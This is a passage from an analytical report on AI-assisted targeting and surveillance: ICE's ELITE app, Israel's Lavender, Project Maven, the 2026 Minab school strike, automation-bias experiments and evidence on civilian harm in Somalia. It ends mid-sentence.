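Both accounts could be accurate about different parts of the tool. The language models may only tidy addresses, while the rest of ELITE turns the addresses into a map of people to arrest. The Israeli army made a similar argument when it called Lavender a database. The weakness in the DHS argument is that officers use addresses to choose which door to knock on, and in Woodburn they chose which car to follow partly because of a concentration of addresses and number plates.

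ELITE remained in use in September 2026. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that it comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. New officers could use it before they had passed background checks, during a hiring surge that added more than 12,000 employees. DHS had not published the privacy assessment that Loftus says the law requires. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, found that the contract left unclear whether ELITE was a separate product or part of ImmigrationOS, a larger Palantir platform for ICE. The legal organisation Just Futures Law has sued to obtain Palantir's contracts and ICE's training material.

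### When a mistake leads to an arrest

ICE released M-J-M-A- within days of arresting her, after her lawyers went to court. Judge Kasubhai then ordered the officers involved to testify in person. In February 2026, he barred ICE from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the officer first has probable cause to believe the person is likely to escape before one can be obtained. He also required a report every 30 days on any such arrests, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government had argued that ICE's acting director had already told agents, in a January memo, to assess the risk of escape and record their reasons. It appealed in April.

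The Oregon court published a detailed opinion on the officers' methods less than four months after the arrest, while Habib Rahman, who lost five close relatives in the Takhar strike, never got a court to examine the American intercepts. But the Oregon order does not restrict ELITE itself, so officers can keep using it to decide where to go, provided they make an individual judgment before each warrantless arrest.

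Some consequences of an arrest are irreversible. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* mentions a Florida man whom police arrested after a false face recognition match. He spent 83 days in jail and lost his job and his car, and his family became homeless. People whom ICE has deported may find it hard to challenge their arrests from abroad.

Domestic law can also let people correct a record before anyone acts on it. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, an American agency that runs a covered "matching program" must notify people and let them check the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no sign that ICE had done this for people in ELITE, but they could not establish that the act covers the tool.

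Officials can order far more arrests than missile strikes because an arrest costs an agency much less and a wrongful one causes less outcry than a death. Stephen Miller, President Trump's homeland security adviser, publicly set a goal of 3,000 immigration arrests a day, nearly nine times the daily number of targets that American forces struck in Iran. At the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender, 300 of those arrests would be mistakes each day. Within 13 days, the total would exceed the 3,700 people whom Lavender would have marked wrongly at its peak. One ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A team with seven arrests late in the afternoon has a reason to accept a weak lead, just as Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days without targets.

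### Arrests as evidence that the system works

An agency that wants to know whether its flags are any good will probably look at its arrests. This can mislead it even if every arrest is justified. Suppose 5 percent of drivers on each of two roads carry something illegal, but software sends most of the police to the first road:

| | First road | Second road |
|---|---|---|
| Cars searched | 900 | 100 |
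| Arrests | 45 | 5 |
| Arrests per search | 5% | 5% |

If police search nine times as many cars on one road as on another, and searches on both roads lead to arrests at the same rate, the first road will produce nine times as many arrests. Software trained on these arrest totals will treat the first road as nine times as dangerous and send 90 percent of the searches there again. The following year's arrests will show the same pattern. More data does not correct the mistake, because police collect the data where the software sends them.

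Dividing arrests by searches solves that problem, but the agency still needs a comparison. If searches of flagged cars find contraband 8 percent of the time, the flag is useful only if searches of similar unflagged cars find it less often. To measure this, police would have to search some cars at random, and American law generally forbids searches without suspicion. They could at least record every flagged stop that found nothing, such as Alek Schott's, which a database of arrests would omit.

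An arrest can also become a reason for another. A former Xinjiang resident told Human Rights Watch that a week after police released him from detention, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police took him to a station and advised him to stay away from public places. The record of his detention apparently still counted against him.

The same could happen with ELITE. If any past contact with the immigration authorities counts as an immigration nexus, a lawful resident whom ICE arrests by mistake gains one or adds to an existing one. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports on Maine court records showing that ICE's data on its subjects can also feed CBP's border screening. An officer there may take an entry from a second agency for independent confirmation, even though it stems from one mistaken arrest. No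 published study has measured how often this happens in any of the three systems.

### How a traffic stop hides the flag

One night in May 2026, Sergeant James Beck of the Montana Highway Patrol stopped Kyle William Olson's car on Interstate 90. Beck told Olson that he had stopped him because the licence plate was slightly obstructed. Officers tested Olson's blood and charged him with driving under the influence. Olson told Cox that he was carrying marijuana home to Wisconsin from the licensed California farm where he worked, and that the authorities later charged him with possession with intent to distribute.

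A document Olson received during the criminal case gave another reason. Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol agent on the Spokane targeting team, had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Phelps had also reviewed Olson's criminal record and sent the information to Beck before the stop.

Parallel construction is the practice of concealing where a case began by building a second, ordinary explanation for it. Reuters reported in 2013 that a Drug Enforcement Administration unit passed on tips from sources including the NSA, and that agents were instructed to "recreate" the trail so that the case seemed to start with normal police work.

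American law makes this easy to do with cars. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the officer has probable cause to believe that the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's motive. A judge reviewing Olson's stop would therefore start by asking whether something covered the plate. The judge might never consider whether the financial pattern distinguishes drug traffickers from seasonal farm workers, and a defence lawyer who does not know about the flag cannot raise the question.

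The Border Patrol could reply that the tip was right, since the car contained drugs, and that the plate was a genuine reason to stop it. But one successful search does not show how many other drivers have the same financial pattern. Even if an agency has good reasons to keep its methods from smugglers, a judge could privately examine evidence of how common the pattern is, as judges do with other secret material, if the prosecution disclosed that a flag existed.

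Drivers who have done nothing wrong are the least likely to find out why they were stopped. Olson got the document because prosecutors had charged him and had to hand over evidence. When a search finds nothing, prosecutors usually bring no charges and disclose no evidence, so the driver goes home believing that the stop was about a licence plate or a lane change. The messages behind Schott's stop came out only because he sued.

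## What the approving human can check

People inside a building on a target list cannot dispute a mistake, so the person approving the strike has the last chance to catch it. How much that person can catch depends mainly on which evidence they can see and how long they have to read it.

### On the screen and in the file

An officer using Maven sees suggested targets and a ranking of weapons for each, and staff keep the supporting intelligence in the target's electronic folder. The Pentagon's target-development platform displays alerts when old intelligence needs rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Little is public about the screen officers see when approving a target, so outsiders can't tell whether an image's date appears beside the target or several clicks away.

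People other than the approver also check targets. For a fixed target in Iran, military lawyers examine a list that US Central Command has compiled over decades, and reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, which Albergotti's sources describe as common practice. But a reviewer often needs to see an old and a new image side by side to notice a change, and nobody requests the comparison until a reviewer has noticed something.

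An approving officer can do two quite different jobs with this material. One is to confirm that staff followed the procedure, and the other is to judge whether the target is right. For the truck in the invented case and a building nearby, the questions might be:

| Confirming the procedure | Judging the target |
|---|---|
| Does the file list two sources? | Could both be wrong for the same reason? |
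| Is the phone's location recent? | Is the commander in the truck, or only his phone? |
| Has a lawyer reviewed the estimate of civilian harm? | Has anyone got into the truck since then? |
| Is the building on the validated list? | What do people use the building for today? |

An officer can answer every question in the left column from the record, so a wrong record will still pass these checks. In El Buur, staff mistook a woman for a man, yet the strike complied with the rules of engagement.

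*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human can intervene. The person may not understand the system well enough, be unable to follow every step, be too slow, or trust the machine too much. In one case the paper describes, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a human catches the mistake by watching the video and seeing that he has no weapon. Review works here because the video is evidence about the man himself. An officer who had only the software's label and a written summary of it could not have caught the mistake.

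### Minutes per target

The time available for review follows from three numbers:

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours worked × 60) / (targets × reviewers needed for each target)

The military has not published how many people reviewed the targets in Iran. The table therefore takes the two staffing figures that Maven's supporters compare, 20 people with the software and about 2,000 in the 2003 targeting cell. It applies them to the average pace of the war (340 targets a day) and to its first day (1,000), assuming 12-hour shifts:

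| Staff | Targets per day | One reviewer each | Two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 340 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 1,000 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2,000 | 340 | 71 hours | 35 hours |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

The comparison overstates the older cell's analysis time, because Drew Cukor estimated that only 3 percent of staff time went on analysis. But 3 percent of 24 hours is still 43 minutes per target, three times what the 20-person team would have on the busiest day if its members did nothing but review.

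Staff can also review fixed targets before a war begins, so the pace of the first day does not show how long anyone spent on a particular building. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, relaying The Washington Post, says hundreds of new locations reportedly went onto potential target lists in the weeks before the attack on Iran. Former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

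### Twenty seconds per name

In the shortest reported review, officer B. spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked as a junior militant. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The check covered only the target's sex, so any man listed by mistake would have passed.

B. also said that an officer handled dozens of such names a day. At 20 seconds each, three dozen would take 12 minutes. Officers had other work, but on these figures the number of names alone cannot explain why the checks were so short. It seems that the army, having accepted the list as about 90 percent accurate, did not think a longer check was worth the time.

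The army responds that its directives require an independent examination of each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also consider the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. But that explanation is compatible with quick approvals, because a commander who accepts a one-in-ten chance of error has also decided that an officer need not spend an hour trying to reduce it.

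### Experiments with machine advice

Experiments can separate the effect of a machine's recommendation from the effects of haste and orders. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features hidden.

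In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

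In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to get the answer themselves. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the algorithm gave wrong advice in these rounds, a cadet had an 8 percent chance of following it and a member of the public had an 18 percent chance. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested, in 8.5 percent of rounds compared with 4.6 percent when it was not. Testing made little difference to how often the public changed their answers.

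The cadets got 77 percent of the practice answers right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. A difference between the groups remains after adjusting for this gap in skill. That doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include many rounds in which a cadet was already right and kept the answer after the algorithm agreed. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, of which about 524 would have included advice from an algorithm, and the calculation uses 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them. Distrust of machines can still kill people.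 Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, by their account, rejected a correct identification of the aircraft as civilian by the ship's systems.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports much greater deference. In two experiments, 558 people saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave random feedback on each answer. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to little more than half.

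The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between these results. At least in the easier rounds, participants in the aircraft task could still see the wings on the screen when the advice arrived, while Holbrook's participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory. An officer who has a summary but no image is closer to the situation of Holbrook's participants.

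### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the experiments show that advice alone can change a person's answer, even when the advice is worthless. The experiments can't show how often trained staff make the same mistake, because no lives depended on the participants' answers, no colleague or lawyer checked them, and the cadets were students who earned very little course credit for taking part.

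Some differences from the laboratory should make these errors less likely in a headquarters, where an analyst may have hours and can ask for more evidence. Others should make them more likely. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven may see the suggested target first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so an attentive participant could learn to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People who use a system that is almost always right get little practice at catching its mistakes.

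These tasks did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no machine has alerted them. They also don't cover a commander's orders. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require staff to accept an algorithm's output, the fault lies with the organisation, not with the operator's judgment. This distinction matters for the strike on Minab, where commanders reportedly knew about the warnings and went ahead.

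### The Minab school strike, 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the war, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, began sending pupils home and telephoning their parents. One teacher, Nasim Neyestani, called the families of her 22 pupils, and 14 of the children left in time. Between about 11:15 and 11:30, a missile hit the school. Teachers had moved some of the children into the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that room soon afterwards. Neyestani and her other eight pupils died there. Airwars (2026) compiled these accounts from survivors, relatives and Iranian media. Weapons specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk cruise missile.

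The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. A wall separated it from the base by 2016, although the naval installation was still less than 100 yards away, according to Air Force Times. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils. Reuters also found the school in a local business listing.

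The American record did not change. An analyst noted the differences in 2019, but the note stayed in a separate tool and never reached the official target database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, and that the target database's replacement is years behind schedule. A letter from Senator Kaine's office says staff continued to revalidate the school as a military target after the analyst raised concerns. Each review could confirm that the entry matched the database and still miss the error, which was in the database itself.

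Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike on a school in Iran from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports for CNN that databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

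Analysts did not manage to update all the information before the attack. It is also unclear whether anyone began the optional vetting by outside intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting on the first day of a campaign. Staff had known about fixed sites like this one for years, so time was short because of the date of the attack and the number of targets, not because a target was about to escape.

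The review after the strike was incomplete as well. Within a week, staff had finished the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July, commanders had not ordered the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but another source said both could have happened at the same time. Central Command also restricted access to the investigation's interviews, so officers still approving strikes in Iran could not learn from them.

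### People, software or both

In March, most accounts blamed people. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, said that analysts had missed publicly available information about the school and changes in satellite pictures. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have prevented it.

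By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation had described a longer chain of failures. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, cites a Bloomberg report that the inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

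These accounts agree that people left a wrong entry in the database, and they are otherwise compatible. If Maven took its information about the site from that entry, its recommendation repeated an old human mistake. An officer might then have counted the validated target and the recommendation as two reasons to strike, though both came from one record. Albergotti is probably right that image-comparison software could have detected the playground, but only if someone had run it on the building, and none of the published accounts shows that anyone did.

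The September reporting does not establish how much the recommendation influenced anyone. It comes from unnamed officials, and "heavy reliance" could mean that an officer never opened the file or that a headquarters had cut its review staff because Maven was fast. Maven's logs might record what appeared on the screen and how long the file stayed open, but nobody has published them.

### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

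Estimates of the number killed range from 156 to 182. The prosecutor of Minab county gave the figure of 156 in April, after DNA tests, revising an earlier count of 168. The revised count consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars counts 157 to 168 dead, including at least 123 children, and has names for at least 157. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission counted 157. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the number at 175 or more.

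The highest figure, which Cohen cites from Iranian state media, is 168 children and 14 adults dead. This may be a mix-up, since early reports gave 168 as the total for children and adults together. Airwars' list of names makes a toll of around 157 more likely.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and the command kept it. An official told Cohen that the inquiry was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years. Another account, from an official who spoke to the Associated Press (2026), was that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he called the site an active Revolutionary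 Guard base and did not accept responsibility. President Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible.

### A second reviewer with different evidence

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets. Adding a second reviewer strengthens this check less than it seems to if both reviewers read the same file. Suppose that 100 targets are wrong, that the file contains a clue to the error in only 30 cases, and that each reviewer independently spots 80 percent of the errors that have a clue. One reviewer would catch 24 of the 100 errors, two would catch about 29, and ten would catch no more than 30.

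If the second reviewer gets a recent satellite image and internet access instead of the file, and finds half of what the first reviewer missed, the two of them catch 62. Staff could also hide the target's label from the second reviewer and ask what the building is. With no recommendation to defer to, someone looking at a courtyard with playground markings would have a fair chance of answering "a school".

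### Warnings that someone has to answer

Software can also search for evidence against a target. By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, and no published test shows how many wrong targets the changes catch.

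Low precision matters much less here than in a search for suspects, because a false alarm here wastes a reviewer's time, while one in that search can kill a civilian. Suppose that 1 percent of 13,000 targets are really civilian buildings, and that the software flags 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the others. It would raise 1,391 flags, of which 104 would be correct, a precision of 7 percent. Checking them all at half an hour each would take about 700 hours, which twenty people could do in three days.

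Commanders can still ignore a flag, as they reportedly did before Minab. A warning would be harder to bypass if the system held the target until somebody attached new evidence or signed a written reason for proceeding without it. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so a long paragraph from a language model about why a building looks military might do harm.

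### Age limits on data

An age limit would have stopped the Minab strike if the commanders had obeyed it, since the imagery was reportedly seven years old. Suppose 1 percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. Of 1,000 entries that staff last checked ten years ago, about 96 would now be wrong, compared with 10 if staff had checked them all within the past year.

The limit has to run from the date of the evidence. If it runs from the date of the last review, a reviewer can make an old entry seem current by confirming it without looking at a new image. The school's repeated revalidation may have had that effect. Staff may use expired entries in wartime, as happened with Israel's target bank, so an expiry date needs the same kind of block as a warning. It also requires enough analysts to renew the entries, and they may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who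 first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### Caps on volume

Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgment as a finite resource. A commander who accepts this could cap daily approvals at the number of targets reviewers have time to check properly. If two people each need an hour per target, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts can handle 120 targets a day. Keeping up with the average pace in Iran would take 57 reviewers, and the first day's 1,000 targets would take 167. Both numbers are small compared with the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell, so the military could give every target two hours of human review and still keep most of the reduction in staff it credits to Maven.

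People could die if a fixed cap stopped a commander from hitting missile launchers that were about to fire. A cap would be easier to defend for prepared targets such as buildings, because strikes on them can usually wait a day. A cap also only gives people time to check a target, and cannot ensure that they use it well. B. could have spent far longer than 20 seconds on each name, and the cell in Kabul followed the wrong car for eight hours.

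*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article published by Foreign Policy In Focus, instead proposes a mandatory pause after grave civilian harm, followed by an independent audit and a public account. A pause could not have saved the children in Minab, but it might have protected people near other sites with equally old records, because American forces struck about 12,000 more targets in the following weeks.

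## Field evidence on civilian harm

Maven's supporters expect the software to save civilians, while its critics expect it to lead to more strikes and more deaths. Records of real operations could help settle the argument, but nobody has published the necessary comparison.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison would count civilian harm in the same way for strikes planned with and without the software, and both groups would need the same kinds of target, similar surroundings and the same rules on acceptable harm. If one group contained mostly desert camps, it would look safer regardless of the software's effect. If investigators interviewed villagers after some strikes but only watched drone video after others, the strikes followed by interviews would probably look more harmful, because video doesn't show people under rubble.

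Because software may also increase the number of strikes, the total has to be split into two parts:

civilians harmed = number of strikes × average harm per strike

Such a comparison would have to be large. If civilians were harmed in 20 percent of strikes without the software and 15 percent with it, a study would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. American forces hit far more targets than that in Iran, but Foreign Policy in Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the strikes, which leaves hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

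In 2018 the Pentagon had a better opportunity to measure Maven's effect on civilian harm. By Kraus's account, Maven reached more than 60 sites that year, including at least eight in Afghanistan. Analysts could have compared the change in civilian harm at sites that received it early with the change at sites that did not yet have it. There is no published evidence that anyone did. A military spokesperson told Airwars, for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), that there was "no way of knowing" whether one particular strike had used AI.

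Gaza does not offer a clean comparison either. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contrasts the Israeli army's claim of greater precision with evidence that a faster war killed civilians at a higher rate, and does not treat AI as the only cause. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for some targets from one to 15. The death toll alone does not show how much of the harm came from the software and how much from that decision.

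### Maven in Somalia

The nearest thing to a field comparison appeared in November 2026, in The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a joint analysis with Airwars. Its author, Shabibi, used the arrival of Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in December 2017 as the dividing line, and compared the two years before it with the two years after. The main measure was the minimum number of civilians whom Airwars had documented as killed in strikes attributed to American forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

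| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect there being more strikes, and roughly 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

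The number of strikes clearly rose, but the increase in the share that harmed civilians, from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, could be due to chance. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in shares runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The method of counting may also have changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and the later period includes a year after that date. If researchers became better at finding local reports, harm would appear to rise. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, fewer than the 104 that the new analysis counts in four years. The analysis presumably includes less certain strikes or newer information.

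### Other explanations for the rise

Several other things changed at about the same time. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target of a strike there was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept names all of these as possible contributors.

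Strikes began to surge before the software was introduced. Amnesty International counted 34 in the last nine months of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions for civilian harm. US Africa Command said its former special operations commander, Donald Bolduc, had described the targeting standards inaccurately, but it would not say what they were.

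Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when anyone used it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson explained that the first algorithms examined each frame of video separately, so a label appeared when the software found an object in one frame and vanished when it missed the object in the next. The flickering distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. Maven's team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software, and they gradually tried it again. Manson called it "extremely shonky for years after that". Some of the 153 strikes therefore probably took place while Maven was installed but unused.

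Manson said the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". A war in which mistakes attract little attention may not be typical of other wars.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The figures cannot support the stronger claim that Maven caused harm. If the looser rules alone would have doubled the share of harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 2 in 7, and Maven then prevented a quarter of those, the result would be 21 percent, which matches the "more than 1 in 5" that Airwars found. The result would also be 21 percent if the looser rules had made no difference and Maven had increased the share by half.

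The Intercept acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Its analysis is stronger as evidence against the claim that Maven has already made strikes safer, because proponents of that claim have not produced a comparison of their own. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply contains no figures.

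Repeating the comparison with today's much better software would be harder. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

### Tests of Maven's accuracy

In February 2024, Bloomberg reported the best-known accuracy figures, which come from the 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven could do so about 60 percent of the time, or 30 percent in snow, according to Nordot. The Maven figures describe older models.

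They also leave out how often the software mistakes something else for a tank, which is the number that matters most to civilians. Suppose the software finds 60 of 100 tanks. Its precision is 94 percent if it also labels four tractors as tanks, but only 60 percent if it labels 40.

The figures also don't measure how well a soldier and the software perform together. If their misses were independent, the chance that at least one would spot a given tank would be 1 − 0.16 × 0.40, or about 94 percent. A weaker detector can therefore help a stronger one, as when Maven detected the person hiding in the bushes in Somalia. The benefit shrinks if snow or camouflage hides the tank from both, or if the soldier stops looking carefully because the software has found nothing.

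Accuracy also depends heavily on the surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes The Intercept's figure of "below 30 percent" for first-generation models. Bot Mutiny says this figure applied to new terrain with uncertain conditions, and Airwars had earlier given the same figure for desert. These numbers come from different places and tasks, so "30 percent" is not a general measure of Maven's accuracy.

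Retraining can restore much of the accuracy that algorithms lose in unfamiliar conditions. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson said the algorithms performed poorly on snow and tanks early in the war in Ukraine. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight. But a single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, and an army has the fewest local examples at the start of a war.

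Newer military accuracy figures are hard to find. In August 2024, Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the Maven Smart System a "C". AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that his staff tested the algorithms every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and found an improvement each time, but gives no percentages. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages Maven's image recognition, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, also without a figure. DefenseScoop (2024) covered the agency's pilot programme to accredit such models, which could eventually produce comparable results.

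Officials have published no accuracy rate for the war in Iran. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but gives no measurement of that rigour.

Civilian tests suggest that object detectors are still less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (August 2026) described a contest in which teams trained detectors on traffic video from an American city. When the organisers tested these detectors on an unfamiliar city, accuracy fell by 43 percent overall and by 55 percent for small objects such as distant pedestrians. The contest used street cameras rather than drones, but people seen from a drone are also small and far away.

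### Recognising an object and judging a person

Even a perfect detector could not fully establish whether an attack is lawful. NGA describes Maven's ability as telling "an object from a non-object". Recognising a tank in wartime settles most of the legal question, because tanks are military equipment. For a person, the answer depends on whether he belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities, and whether he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A camera may show some of this, such as a man firing a rifle, but often it shows only that a person is present.

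Suppose a drone films 20 men with rifles, of whom five are militants and the rest are policemen, guards and herders protecting their animals. Software that recognises rifles without error will list all 20 men, of whom 25 percent are militants. Sharper cameras and better training will not improve that percentage. Staff need other information about who the men are and what they are doing, which can be wrong in the same ways as phone records and informers' reports. At Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people in it were farm workers.

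Some American planners would rely on location to avoid this problem at sea. Manson told Bateman that they expect merchant ships and small civilian boats to have time to leave a declared war zone. They could then treat everything in that area as hostile, so an algorithm would only need to detect that something was there. This is safe only if the civilians have left. The algorithm cannot check that, so it would treat a fishing crew that missed the warning like any other detection.

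### CNA's study of how civilians come to harm

The strongest case for a benefit comes from identifying past mistakes that software could have caught. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) did this in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, written for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military. They drew on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents over about 15 years in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

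The study hosted on Policy Commons looked for the mechanism behind each kind of harm, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A precision-guided bomb limits damage to neighbours, but it does not protect a family that staff have mistaken for militants. Another mechanism is misassociation, in which someone attaches correct information to the wrong place. The study describes a pilot who linked information about a threat to the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them.

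Lewis and Ilachinski then matched these mechanisms to existing AI techniques. They recommend four tools as starting points:

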